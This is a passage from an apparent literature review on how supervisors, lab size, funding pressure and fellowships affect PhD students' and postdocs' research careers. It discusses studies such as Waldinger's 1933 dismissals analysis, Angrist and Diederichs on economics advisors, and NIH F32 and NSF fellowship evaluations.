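If supervisors lose out when students have autonomy, pressure for quick results should make them less willing to grant it. Wichmann-Hansen and Herrmann (2017) studied this in Denmark in *Does external funding push doctoral supervisors to be more directive*. According to a summary by Wichmann-Hansen (2024), PhD students perceived their supervisors as more directive when the funding came from outside the university. The grant may cause this, since the PI has promised the funder particular results. But PIs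 who win grants may also be more directive by temperament, and a directive PI can still assign a risky project.

Funders can affect a project before a student arrives. Torka's *Projectification of doctoral training* describes how German funders of doctoral programmes expect applicants to define research in advance as a project with limits on its time, scope and content. A student who joins such a project can still learn to test a hypothesis, but someone else has already framed much of the problem. Danish supervisors quoted by Times Higher Education complained of pressure to produce useful results and publications, and one called it "foolishness" to award a PhD for writing three articles.

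Tenure decisions may have a similar effect, but the evidence is indirect. Shibayama and colleagues surveyed only full professors, so none was waiting for a first permanent post. The more experienced professors tended to leave more of the writing to laboratory members, which Shibayama and colleagues attribute to these professors' relatively secure position. In basic research, members' involvement in planning was associated with more citations only in older laboratories. Experience could explain this as well as security, because a professor who has supervised many students may be better at noticing when a plan is likely to fail.

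Researchers at the University of Hong Kong (2026) argue that short funding cycles and evaluation by output discourage risky research, especially by early-career researchers. *Scientists can't take risks until they are in their 40s*, an opinion piece in University Affairs, makes a similar argument about doctoral programmes. Its author spent five and a half years on a PhD and had time to fail and learn from it, but the author's current students must finish in three or four. Both arguments are plausible, but neither measures how much principal investigators change their choices. Grant renewal dates would allow a better test. If renewal pressure matters, students who join a laboratory in the year before a renewal decision should get safer projects than those who join the same laboratory in the year after.

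Supervisors sometimes assign safe projects for the student's benefit. In their survey of professors' training policies, Shibayama and colleagues described giving safe projects as a way to help PhD students finish on time. In applied laboratories, professors who followed this policy involved members less in planning. In basic laboratories, members did more planning where professors gave students scientifically important projects and monitored them often.

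*The paradox of doctoral training*, a 2025 post on the Node, a website for biologists, criticizes the use of students as "hands" on a PI's grant and proposes giving them small grants of their own. A PI with 25 years' experience replied that many students do not want real independence, and that more than a few would rather have a straightforward project that lets them finish quickly. That may be the right choice for a student who plans to work in industry. Small grants would help students who lack the money to test their own ideas, but would do little for those who just want to finish.

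### What would carry over to machine learning

These surveys mostly concern laboratories where an experiment can take weeks or months. Many machine learning projects are shorter, which makes autonomy less risky for both student and PI. If each project has an even chance of success, a biology student with time for two has a 25% chance of finishing with nothing, while a machine learning student with time for six has a chance of less than 2%. The PI also loses months instead of years when a student's idea fails. The difference between the fields is smaller for projects that need a lot of computing power, because the PI has to decide who may use it, as a biologist does with an expensive microscope.

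Many machine learning students choose their own projects, so they have some of the autonomy that Japanese biologists lack. They may still not explore, because hundreds of them can independently decide to improve the same kind of model on the same benchmark. If the Japanese pattern holds, these students will learn to run a project but not necessarily to find an original one. A PI could help more by questioning a student's choice of problem than by giving her more freedom.

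A survey of machine learning groups would need a different measure of exploration. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama count work on an up-to-date topic as less conventional than work on a traditional one. In machine learning, the newest topic is often the most crowded, so a student who follows the fashion would be counted as exploring. A better measure would be the number of other groups working on the same question when the student chose it.

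Peer learning may also work differently in machine learning groups, which probably have fewer postdocs because computing graduates are much less likely than biologists to become postdocs. Senior students would then have to do more of the teaching, and Feldon and colleagues' evidence for their influence is weaker than for postdocs. Short projects also make it harder for senior students to spare the time. A week spent helping a beginner is about 6% of a four-month project, but only about 0.5% of a four-year one.

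## Evidence from records and natural experiments on what advisors add

Laboratory surveys rely mostly on what trainees and supervisors remember, and few follow trainees long enough to show what a supervisor contributed to their careers. Online academic family trees cover far more people. Volunteers record who trained whom, and researchers link those records to databases of papers. But students and advisors choose each other, so good teaching and good choice of students are hard to tell apart in these records. A few studies address this problem by using events that disrupted the usual pairings, such as dismissals, retirements and deaths.

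### Advisors' records and their students' careers

*The role of mentorship in protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) used the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a public record of mathematicians and their advisors, to count how many students each mathematician trained. Students of advisors who trained few people later trained 37% more students of their own than expected. Among advisors who trained many, students from the first third of the advisor's career trained 29% more than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer. Permanent differences between advisors cannot explain this contrast, since the same people taught both groups. The advisors may have had less time for each student as they grew older, or may have attracted a different kind of student once they were well known.

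Hong, Liu and Ni (2026), in *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, found a similar advantage for younger advisors in 250,838 advisor–student pairs from 312 American universities, covering students who earned their PhDs between 2006 and 2019. Students with early-career advisors published more and received more citations during the PhD and in the five years after it. Their odds of getting a faculty post at an American institution within five years were 16.2% higher than for students of mid-career advisors and 27.5% higher than for those of late-career advisors.

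Older advisors' students had other advantages. In most fields, students of late-career advisors were more likely to keep working with their advisor's co-authors after graduating. Hong and colleagues also looked at graduates who became faculty, adjusting for what these graduates had published as students. In some fields, those with older advisors were more likely to work at universities in the second or third tenth of the rankings.

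An assistant professor who needs papers for tenure has good reason to make sure students publish, so the difference in output may have little to do with teaching skill. The difference does not seem to come from the advisors' own publication records, because adjusting for those made it larger.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to make a closer comparison. Using records of nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, they compared students whose advisors had similar records and reputations, but only some of whose advisors later won a major prize. Students of the future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, to enter the National Academy of Sciences or to become scientific stars. They did best if they worked on their own topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers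 with the advisor.

These students trained before their mentors won the prize, so its fame cannot have attracted them, but ambitious students may well have recognised a future prizewinner already. Roberta Sinatra, who studies scientific careers at the IT University of Copenhagen, told Chemistry World that the results made sense as a sign of "hidden know-how" passing from mentor to student. She also pointed out that the study leaves out students who never published or who left early. If future prizewinners drove more of their students out of science, the comparison would not show it.

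### How sorting can imitate teaching

Suppose a department admits ten strong students, who will each write six papers early in their careers, and ten weaker ones, who will each write two, regardless of who advises them. A famous advisor takes eight of the strong students and two of the weaker ones, and a colleague takes the rest. The famous advisor's students average 5.2 papers and the colleague's 2.8. The difference of 2.4 papers comes entirely from which students each advisor took, but it could be mistaken for the famous advisor's contribution.

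Matching students on grades would miss qualities that an advisor may notice in an interview, such as a good sense of which problems are worth solving. Matching them on their early papers would remove part of what the advisor added from the estimate if the advisor helped with those papers.

The success of an advisor's former students is an especially unreliable guide to what the advisor adds. An advisor who attracts strong students this year probably attracted them five years ago too, so former students' careers will predict current students' careers even if the advisor teaches them nothing.

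### Large groups and small groups

A student in a group of twenty gets less of the PI's time than a student in a group of four. *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examines how group size relates to later careers in chemistry, physics and neuroscience, using publication data and the volunteer-run website Academic Family Tree. An earlier version, *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022), used data on about 310,000 scientists and defined a trainee's group as everyone who finished under the same mentor within five years before or after. A "big" group was in the top quarter by size for its year, and a "small" one was in the bottom quarter. A trainee "survived" by training at least one person within 25 years, so someone who spent a productive career in industry would usually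 count as a dropout.

According to Slashdot's *Study reveals lab size impacts PhD students academic careers*, the published study covers 1.5 million scientists, and academic survival was 38% to 48% lower for trainees from big groups between the 1980s and 1995. Physics World's *Early career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave* reports from the earlier version that, among physics trainees in 1990, 61% of those from small groups survived, compared with 33% of those from large ones.

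The survivors from big groups trained more people and received more citations than the survivors from small ones. In the cohorts of the early 1990s, those from big groups were over-represented among the most-cited scientists by about 16% in chemistry and 18% in physics, down from 35% and 38% in the 1960s.

This advantage may only reflect who survived. If both kinds of group started with trainees whose abilities followed the same bell curve, and the most able survived, the survivors from big groups (the top 33%) would average 1.1 standard deviations above the starting mean, and those from small groups (the top 61%) only 0.6. (The standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of people on a bell curve are within one standard deviation of the mean.) The survivors from big groups would therefore look much better even if their groups had taught them nothing extra.

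The difference in survival is harder to dismiss, because it remained when Xing and colleagues compared trainees with similar early output whose mentors had similar output, citations and career stage. They think the cause is a shortage of mentors' attention. In big groups, trainees who survived had written more papers with their mentor than those who dropped out, while in small groups there was no noticeable difference. But mentors with many trainees may choose to write with the most promising ones.

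The way volunteers fill in the tree could also produce lower survival in big groups. Suppose a chemist trained ten people and three became PIs. If volunteers entered only those three, perhaps because their own students looked them up, the chemist would appear to have run a small group where everyone survived. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that some relationships are missing. They limited the study to the three best-covered fields and adjusted for how productive and well cited each mentor was, but neither step would add the missing trainees to the data.

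Even if the difference is real, large groups may produce more scientists in total. At the survival rates for physics in 1990, a group of twenty produces between six and seven future PIs and a group of five produces three. A student who wants an academic career might therefore prefer the small group. A funder would want to know whether four groups of five, which would produce twelve future PIs, cost more than one group of twenty.

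*Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (Zeng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) examined how often trainees in the biosciences published in highly cited journals, using 239,931 mentor–trainee pairs. Trainees with more peers under the same mentor, and those who wrote a larger share of their papers with the mentor, published more in these journals during training. Afterwards, both groups were less likely to publish in them and published fewer papers there.

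Xing and colleagues found that trainees who wrote more papers with their mentor did better later. This and the finding by Zeng and colleagues could both be true, though they seem to conflict, because the first study counted joint papers and the second measured them as a share of everything the trainee wrote. A trainee with six joint papers out of twelve has more papers with her mentor than one with two out of two, but depends less on the mentor. The finding by Zeng and colleagues also fits the surveys in which autonomy lowered students' early output but improved their later performance. Zeng and colleagues describe their analysis as observational, and they left out pairs who had published nothing together before the trainee graduated.

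### The dismissals of 1933

On 7 April 1933, the new Nazi government passed a law to dismiss Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the German civil service, which included most university professors. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger 2010) used the dismissals to estimate how much the quality of a mathematics department affects its PhD students.

German universities lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors (18%) in 1933 and 1934. Those 41 accounted for 47% of the profession's citation-weighted publications. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and the University of Berlin lost 5 of its 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost none. Most of the vacancies stayed open for years, partly because the state did not want to pay both a dismissed professor's pension and a replacement's salary.

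Waldinger measured each professor's quality by citations to papers published between 1925 and 1932, and averaged the scores for each department in each year. Because the scores were fixed before the dismissals, a department's quality could change only when people left or arrived. Average quality rose in ten departments because the dismissed professors had fewer citations than those who stayed.

The student data include all 690 people who earned a mathematics PhD at a German university between 1923 and 1938. Like Borjas and colleagues, Waldinger used a difference in differences, comparing the change in students' outcomes after 1933 in departments that had lost good professors with the change in other departments. Göttingen's long-standing ability to attract the best students therefore does not distort the result. The comparison is valid only if outcomes in the two kinds of department would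 have followed the same trend without the dismissals. Waldinger also used the dismissals as an instrument for faculty quality, so that professors who moved for other reasons, perhaps to follow good students, would not distort the estimates.

| Outcome | All students | Effect of raising faculty quality by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
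| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Average lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

All four effects are more than half the average in the second column. They are also unusually long-term, because some of these careers continued into the 1980s.

These results may not isolate the effect of losing advisors, because students also lost seminar speakers, admired figures who might have recommended them for jobs, and perhaps some of their ablest classmates. Those who stayed had to work in a frightened department. Waldinger addressed some of these problems. The results did not change when he left out Jewish students, who faced discrimination themselves. He also separated the quality of the remaining faculty from the number of students per professor, and told Times Higher Education that larger classes did not explain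 the damage.

If fear, low morale or poor facilities had been the main cause, the research of the professors who stayed should have suffered too. *Peer Effects in Science*, a companion study, found that losing good colleagues in their own department did not reduce professors' output, although losing good co-authors did. Students therefore seem to have lost something that established researchers did not need from their department. It could be teaching, but it could also be contacts, since a letter from a famous mathematician might help a student become a professor without making her a better mathematician.

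The estimates also cover whole departments, including students whose own advisor kept his post but whose department lost other professors, so they do not show how much a student would gain by changing advisors within a department. Waldinger concluded that PhD training should be concentrated in large programmes at a small number of excellent universities. That would work only if teaching there did not get worse as the programmes grew.

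### Advisors who retired, moved or died

*Evaluating Professor Value-added* (Kikuchi and Nakajima, 2017) compares advisors within the graduate physics programme of the University of Tokyo. The data cover 119 advisors and 1,484 students who earned doctorates between 1970 and 2004. When a professor there leaves, the students almost always stay and continue under someone else, often the laboratory's second-in-command. About 14% of students changed advisor between the master's degree and the doctorate, just over half of them because the advisor had retired, moved or died. The study excludes students who changed for their own reasons.

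Kikuchi and Nakajima looked at the spread of students' results after the students lost their advisor. On average these students did not do worse, which makes sense because some new advisors will be better than the old one and others worse. Changing advisors should make no difference to anyone if all advisors are equally good, but if advisors differ a great deal, students with a new one should improve or fall back by more than earlier students of the same professor did.

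Suppose the departing advisor adds *a* to a student's doctoral output and the new one adds *b*. The switch changes the student's result by *b* − *a*, and the average square of this change is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

where σ is the standard deviation of advisor quality and ρ the correlation between the old and new advisors' quality. Nobody knows ρ, but it cannot be below −1, so the average square is at most 4σ². Dividing the extra variation after a switch by four therefore gives a minimum for σ². Before making this comparison, Kikuchi and Nakajima subtracted each student's gain during the master's degree, so that a generally able student would not make the doctoral advisor look good.

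Kikuchi and Nakajima found that an advisor one standard deviation better than another raises a student's doctoral output by at least 0.54 standard deviations. Similar studies of undergraduate teaching find effects on grades of about 0.05 standard deviations. Such an advisor also adds 0.64 first-author papers in top journals to a student's output. The effect was still strong when Kikuchi and Nakajima used only advisors' deaths and moves, which students could hardly have foreseen. It also remained when they gave students no credit for papers written with their advisor.

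The estimate seems too large, however. The average student in the sample published only 0.39 first-author papers in these journals, so advisors could differ by as much as 0.64 only if a few added a great deal and most added very little. The estimate also depends on ρ, the correlation between the old and new advisors' quality. The minimum of 0.54 assumes that every good advisor's students went to a bad one and vice versa. If the new advisors' quality were unrelated to the old ones', the same data would imply 0.76. If the correlation were 0.5, as it might be when a laboratory's second-in-command takes over, the figure would be 1.08, and advisors alone would account for more variation than there is in students' output.

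Part of the extra variation must therefore have another source. A change of advisor may disrupt one student's experiment and give another the freedom to pursue a better idea. The average effect would then be close to zero, as Kikuchi and Nakajima found, but the spread would grow even if all advisors were equally good. The size of the increase also depends on the comparison group. The spread grew only a little relative to the last cohort before the professor left, but considerably relative to laboratories matched on how likely their professor was to leave.

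The better-known research on scientists' deaths mostly concerns colleagues. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) found that after a star life scientist died suddenly, co-authors' quality-adjusted publication output fell by 5% to 8%. A student may depend more on her advisor than an established co-author does on a star, but she also has more time to find a substitute.

### Star economists and their students

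*Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2024) examines the advisor effect in economics at Berkeley, Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Northwestern, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. Its main sample has 5,676 people who earned PhDs there between 1994 and 2017. The outcome is the number of papers each graduate published in 137 much-cited journals in the six years after the PhD. The average was 1.56, and about half published none.

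The busiest tenth of advisors account for about half of all advising relationships. Students usually have more than one advisor, so Angrist and Diederichs averaged the characteristics of each student's advisors. In the simplest comparisons, students of successful advisors did better on every measure.

| Difference between students' advisors | Difference in students' papers |
|---|---|
| One more paper per advisor in the previous five years | +0.12 |
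| At least one advisor in the top tenth for research | +0.70 |
| At least one advisor in the top tenth for number of students | +0.47 |
| One more paper per former student | +0.43 |

When Angrist and Diederichs included all three average characteristics together, advisors' research and their former students' success still predicted students' papers, but the number of students an advisor had did not. Students who cited an advisor's work in their thesis published 0.23 more papers than those who did not, perhaps because they worked on topics the advisor understood well.

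Writing a paper with an advisor before graduating made no detectable difference, though only 193 of the 5,676 had done so. The comparison adjusts for having published anything by graduation, so economics students who publish with their advisor seem to do about as well as those who publish without their advisor.

All these comparisons suffer from the sorting problem. Angrist and Diederichs therefore asked whether a school's graduates as a whole do better in years when it has better advisors. Using the average for the whole school removes the effect of how students and advisors were matched within it. In the invented department above, the twenty students average four papers however they divide themselves between the two advisors. If the famous advisor leaves and the same kind of students keep coming, that average will fall only if the advisor was making students better.

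Angrist and Diederichs grouped graduates by school and three-year period, and controlled for permanent differences between schools and general changes over time. Only the advisors' own research still clearly predicted students' success. Each additional paper per advisor was associated with 0.16 more papers per student, slightly more than in the simple comparison but with a wider margin of error. The estimate for the number of students an advisor had was close to zero. The estimate for former students' success was positive but smaller than before, and could be due to chance. The estimates for co-authorship and citing an advisor were too imprecise to be useful.

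They also followed 388 advisors who changed universities and whose former students had been among the most successful. When these advisors arrived at a new university, the research output of its graduates hardly changed. The moves were real, since in a similar group of busy advisors, the students they advised and the theses that cited them shifted to the new university.

The absence of a jump is consistent with stars adding nothing, but also with their adding a good deal for their own students. Suppose a new star advises five of the 25 students in a cohort and raises the output of each by 0.70 papers, the full difference in the simple comparison. The cohort's average would rise by only 0.14 papers, or 9%, and differences between small cohorts could easily hide a change of that size.

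Using school averages also doesn't solve every selection problem. A department that hires productive economists may attract better applicants the following year, which would make its professors look like better teachers. If so, the estimate of 0.16 is too high. But applicants probably also notice famous advisors with many successful students, and the estimates for those characteristics did not hold up in the same test. This makes it somewhat more likely that active researchers teach their students something useful.

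### What happens when a programme grows

Angrist and Diederichs found no sign that graduates of larger cohorts publish less on average, as they should if advisors' attention were the limiting factor. Each additional student in a cohort was associated with 1.4 to 1.6 more papers in total, about as many as the average student published. When the model let this contribution vary with cohort size, it barely changed. In the version that compares each school with itself, the fortieth student in a cohort adds only about 0.06 fewer papers than the twentieth. They conclude that these departments have spare advising capacity and could cheaply produce more research by admitting more students.

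Stuen and colleagues showed that a science department's current output grew roughly in proportion to its number of students. In economics, graduates' later output also seems to grow in proportion to student numbers. A larger programme could then produce more research and more researchers, at least within the range of sizes these departments have tried.

The argument for expansion is strongest at programmes that turn away many good applicants. MIT's economics department admitted 27 of 895 applicants in 2024, and the best of those it rejected were probably almost as promising as some of those it accepted. A programme that already admits most of its good applicants would have to take weaker ones to expand. An extra economist needs an office and a few hours of advice a month, while an extra biologist needs a bench, reagents and someone to teach her to use the equipment. Xing and colleagues found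 lower survival rates in big groups, which is a reason for caution about expansion in the laboratory sciences.

The gain to science as a whole would also be smaller than the gain to the school. Many of the applicants MIT rejects go to other good programmes and publish anyway. Top journals print a limited number of articles, so a paper by an extra MIT graduate may displace someone else's. A study of cohort size at eight schools cannot detect such losses, because they occur elsewhere. The schools also did not vary cohort size at random. If they took more students in years with stronger applicants, the estimate would understate the harm from crowding.

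### Comparing the estimates

The table lists the main estimates. Their sizes are not directly comparable because some refer to one advisor, some to a whole group and some to a department.

| Study | Design | Field | Outcome | Estimate | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malmgren and colleagues | Advisor records | Mathematics | Students trained later | For prolific advisors, 29% above expectation early in their careers and 31% below it late | Different students may choose older advisors |
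| Ma and colleagues | Matched records | Four sciences | Prizes, academy membership or stardom | 2 to 4 times as likely with a future prizewinner | Future prizewinners attract better students |
| Xing and colleagues | Matched records | Chemistry, physics, neuroscience | Training anyone within 25 years | 38–48% lower after a big group | Trainees who left may be missing from the records |
| Zeng and colleagues | Matched records | Biosciences | Later papers in highly cited journals | Fewer after a bigger group | Sorting into groups |
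| Hong and colleagues | Adjusted records | Most fields | Faculty post within five years | 27.5% higher odds with an early-career than a late-career advisor | Students sort by advisor's age |
| Waldinger | Dismissals | Mathematics | Dissertation in a top journal | +13 points per standard deviation of faculty quality | Departments lost more than advisors |
| Kikuchi and Nakajima | Departures | Physics | Doctoral output | At least 0.54 standard deviations per standard deviation of advisor quality | Disruption also increases the spread |
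| Angrist and Diederichs, by student | Adjusted records | Economics | Papers within six years | +0.12 per advisor paper | Good students choose productive advisors |
| Angrist and Diederichs, by school | School averages over time | Economics | Papers within six years | +0.16 per advisor paper | Better faculty attract better applicants |

The three designs that deal with sorting most directly are all consistent with a real advisor effect. Waldinger's is the most convincing on whether training matters, because the government chose whom to dismiss for reasons unrelated to the students. It is less useful for choosing between advisors in the same department. Kikuchi and Nakajima address that choice, but their estimate is probably too high.

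Anyone using these results also has to know in advance which advisors are good. Kikuchi and Nakajima estimated how much advisors differ without identifying the best ones. In economics, the advisor and student characteristics that Angrist and Diederichs measured together explain at most 14% of the variation in graduates' output, so a funder could give every student one of the most productive advisors and still mispredict how most of their careers would turn out. If a funder must choose advisors from their records, the economics results support judging them by their recent research rather than by a list of famous former students, which may show only that good students used to apply.

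## Comparisons of fellowships, assistantships and training grants

Funders can rarely tell in advance which advisors are good, but they can choose how to pay trainees. A fellowship, a research assistantship and a training grant may all provide the same stipend. When they do, any difference in what trainees later produce must come from the conditions attached to the money, the prestige of winning it, or who receives it.

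### What the source of pay could change

A fellowship frees a student from teaching and from working on the PI's grant, so she can take a riskier project. Her PI also has one fewer salary to raise money for and may have more time to do research with her. But if she pursues her own idea, the PI gains less from her work and has less reason to teach her, and as a beginner she may choose a bad project.

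A PI needs a research assistant's results for the grant, so has good reason to teach her whatever the work requires and to notice quickly when it goes wrong. The assistant sees how an experienced scientist runs a project, but she may learn little about how to choose a project.

A training grant adds courses, seminars and a group of fellow trainees. Its leaders have to persuade the funder to renew it, so they have a reason to step in when a PI neglects a student.

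A fellowship's prestige could help its holder's career even if the money made no difference. A hiring committee with two equally good candidates may pick the one who held a well-known fellowship, and she may then publish more because she got the better job. She benefits, but science as a whole may not, since the other candidate would have done just as well in the post.

### Postdocs near the pay line

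At MIT, postdocs with fellowships were associated with more papers per laboratory than other postdocs, but fellowship committees had chosen them for their promise. A fairer comparison is between people who narrowly won a fellowship and people who narrowly missed one.

The F32 is NIH's main fellowship for individual postdocs. Reviewers score each application (lower is better), and an institute is supposed to fund the best-scored applications first until its money runs out. The score at which the money runs out is the pay line. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) studies F32 applications from 1980 to 2000, using the steep fall in the chance of funding around the pay line as an instrument.

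The study found that a fellowship led to about one more paper over the next five years, which it reports as a gain of roughly 20%. Its more exact figures, a rise from 4.6 papers to about 5.3, imply a gain of 0.7 papers, or 15%. The chance of publishing anything rose by 11%, and the chance of publishing at least five papers rose by 23%.

R01 grants, which averaged $1.7 million in the study, also added about one paper over five years. Unsuccessful R01 applicants published about 14 papers in that time. The fellowship looks like much better value, but both estimates depend on what the unsuccessful applicants did after they were turned down.

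### What rejected applicants do instead

Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, list the usual options for a postdoc who does not get an F32. She can join her mentor's research grant, take a place on a training grant, apply to a foundation, resubmit her application or leave academic research. A place on the mentor's grant is often available because research grants pay for most American postdocs, and the mentor who sponsored her application presumably wants her in the laboratory.

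Applicants seem to treat grant-funded posts as a substitute for fellowships. While NIH's budget was doubling, new F32 fellowship applications fell from about 2,100 in 1998 to about 1,500 in 2002. Heggeness and colleagues suggest that the larger budget created more postdoc positions on research grants. Jacob and Lefgren found signs of similar substitution among R01 applicants. Of the papers they examined, 83% named at least one funder, and unsuccessful applicants' papers were no less likely to name one.

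Jacob and Lefgren's estimate is therefore the difference between a fellowship and the next-best option. It combines the effect of keeping some people in academic research with the effect of making postdocs more productive. In an invented example, a fellow writes 5.3 papers in five years, a postdoc on a PI's grant writes 5.0, and someone who leaves academic research writes 1.0. If one rejected applicant in ten leaves, the rejected applicants average 4.6 papers. The gap is 0.7, as in the study, but only 0.3 of it is the difference between fellows and other postdocs. The other 0.4 arises because some rejected applicants left research.

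The estimate is also a poor guide to what would happen if NIH abolished the F32. All the applicants would then compete for places on other grants, and more of them would have to leave. Jacob and Lefgren therefore expect the programme's total effect to be much larger than their estimate.

Spending more on research in general may have a different result. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* compares biomedical postdocs before and after NIH's budget began to grow quickly in the late 1990s. Their productivity changed little, but they spent longer as postdocs.

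### When officials depart from the scores

In *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, Ginther and Heggeness (2020) argue that regression discontinuity is the wrong method for F32s because institutes do not simply follow the scores. They interviewed staff at four NIH institutes and analysed applications from 1996 to 2008. Programme staff read the full applications and argue for those that suit the institute's priorities, and the director or a delegate decides. Staff sometimes pass over an applicant with a good score in favour of one with a worse score.

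Only 10.7% of applicants were in funding rounds where the institute followed the scores exactly. Including rounds with less than 10% of decisions out of order raises the share to 48%. Across all rounds, about one applicant in eight received a decision that did not match their score.

This weakens the method but does not by itself rule it out. A "fuzzy" regression discontinuity requires only that the chance of funding jumps at the line. Suppose it jumps from 20% to 80%, and later output rises by 0.4 papers. Dividing 0.4 by the 60-point jump gives an effect of about 0.7 papers for applicants whose funding depended on which side of the line they fell. Ginther and Heggeness set the 10% limit themselves, and Jacob and Lefgren found a strong relationship between scores and funding.

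A more serious problem is that institutes can move the pay line by shifting money between rounds and programmes after staff have seen the applications. If an institute finds extra money to fund a promising group who would otherwise have just missed out, the people just above the final line will be better than those just below it. Comparing the two groups would then overstate the fellowship's effect, because they already differed in ability.

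The skipped and reached applicants also provide evidence about selection. Reached applicants were 5.1 percentage points less likely than skipped ones to win a later NIH research grant, even though only the reached applicants had received the fellowship. Reviewers' scores evidently predicted this kind of success better than staff's choices did. This does not prove that staff chose badly, because they may have had other aims, such as supporting a neglected topic.

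### The chance of a later R01

Heggeness and colleagues matched fellows with similar applicants who did not get the fellowship, rather than relying on the pay line. In their main sample, 20.4% of fellows and 12.2% of unsuccessful applicants later won an R01 or equivalent grant, a gap of 8.2 percentage points. The gap was 2.6 points after matching on review score alone, and 4.6 points after also matching on institute, funding round and personal characteristics. An earlier version, *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (2018), reported a gap of 4.6 to 6.1 points.

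Oddly, matching on more characteristics raises the estimate. One possible reason is that when matches must also be close in age, degree and field, their scores may be less alike, so fellows are paired with weaker applicants. In a smaller sample with better-balanced groups, matching on score alone gave a gain of only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. A gain of about three points seems more plausible than one of five or six.

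Matching cannot remove differences that staff saw in the applications but the data do not record. Heggeness and colleagues argue that these differences are small in such a select group. The later record of reached applicants somewhat supports this, since staff do not seem to have picked out future R01 winners whom the reviewers had missed.

Fellows were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely than rejected applicants to apply for another NIH research grant. Heggeness and colleagues suggest that writing a proposal early in one's career makes later applications less daunting. That may be true, but it cannot explain why fellows did better, because the rejected applicants had written proposals too. Encouragement, freedom and prestige remain possible explanations.

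An F32 cost up to $60,000 a year in 2018, or about $120,000 for a typical two years. If it raises a fellow's chance of winning an R01 by three percentage points, NIH spends about $4 million on fellowships for each additional R01 winner. The net cost is lower, because another grant would often have paid the same postdoc. The benefit may be smaller too, because NIH can fund only a limited number of R01s and a former fellow may win one that would otherwise have gone to another scientist.

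### NSF fellows and honorable mentions

NSF publishes a list of "honorable mentions" alongside its Graduate Research Fellowship awards. These students receive recognition but no money, and most probably support themselves through research or teaching assistantships, so comparing them with fellows is a rough test of fellowships against assistantships.

Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program*, surveyed 7,014 fellows and 3,199 applicants who received honorable mentions in the 1994–2011 competitions. They did the study for NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. To estimate the fellowship's effects, they compared winners with non-winners only among applicants whom reviewers had placed in the second-highest quality group, and weighted the two sets of applicants to make their backgrounds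 similar.

Women made up 57% of the fellows in this group but only 40% of the honorable mentions. NSF aims to broaden participation in science, so it probably did not choose between these applicants on expected output alone. This makes the comparison more convincing, provided the weighting adjusts for the differences in background.

The table gives the main results as effect sizes, with zero meaning no difference. An effect of 0.25 on the number of papers means the average fellow would have more papers than about 60% of honorable mentions.

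| Outcome | Effect of the fellowship |
|---|---|
| Finished a PhD within ten years | +0.44 |
| Time taken by those who finished | None detected |
| Opportunity to choose research projects | +0.10 |
| Training received in research, teaching, industry and policy | −0.10 |
| Journal articles during graduate school | None detected |
| Applied for a grant as a PI during graduate school | −0.34 |
| Journal articles after graduate school | +0.25 |
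| Grants won as a PI after graduate school | +0.25 |

Fellows had slightly more choice and slightly less training, as expected if fellowships loosen the tie to a PI. They published no more than the others as students but more afterwards. In Shibayama's survey of Japanese laboratories, autonomy also helped mainly in the long run. But the difference in choice is probably too small to explain most of the difference in later papers.

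The results give little support to the prediction from Fudenberg and colleagues' model that fellows should get a longer phase of fast teaching. Fellows reported less training, and those who finished did not finish sooner. *Interventions to support fellowship application success among predoctoral physician-scientists* also found no significant difference in time to degree among 288 graduates of one MD-PhD programme. Those with an individual NIH fellowship took 7.8 years and the others took 7.9.

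*Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021) followed 3,678 fellows and honorable mentions from five years before the competition to ten years after it. It matched the two groups on field, year, gender, type of university and whether they had already published. Fellows were 2.5 percentage points more likely than honorable mentions to finish the PhD, 5.7 points more likely to take a postdoc as their first job and 4.3 points more likely to start in an academic research post. They were no more likely to start in a tenure-track job, or in a research job when industry jobs are counted.

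Fellows also published about 0.6 more articles, and their articles averaged 4.5 more citations each. Fellows may have done better because they found better advisors, so Graddy-Reed and colleagues looked at 885 students whose advisors had supervised both a fellow and an honorable mention. Fellows still received more citations per article. They were also 7.4 percentage points more likely to have published with their advisor, which is evidence against the worry that fellowships isolate students.

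Graddy-Reed and colleagues conclude that the fellowship helps average students more than top performers. Among the top tenth of students by publications in their area, fellows published no more than honorable mentions. But 12% of fellows reached that top tenth, compared with 7% of honorable mentions. If the fellowship moved some students into that group, comparing only students within it would miss part of the benefit.

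The study cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the prestige, because a fellowship carries more prestige than an honorable mention, which itself carries some. Winners who declined the money don't offer a good test, since they made up fewer than 3% of winners in the 2009–2011 competitions and most had found a more generous fellowship. NSF could learn more by paying some randomly chosen honorable mentions without announcing it. If those students did as well as the fellows, prestige would not be the main cause.

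### Differences by field and gender

Bartolone and colleagues found that the fellowship increased conference presentations more in the geosciences than in other fields, and raised later publications less in the social sciences than elsewhere. They tested many combinations of field and outcome, so some of these differences may be due to chance. An earlier study by Graddy-Reed and colleagues covered only the life sciences. It found that ten years after the award, fellows had published about two-thirds of a paper more, and that the gain came mainly from students who had not published before.

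The risk of losing contact with a PI also depends on the field. Faculty and administrators told Bartolone and colleagues that fellows missed out on the experience of a research assistantship, except in departments where every student joins a laboratory. A biologist with a fellowship still works next to postdocs and senior students every day, while a social scientist may have no such group.

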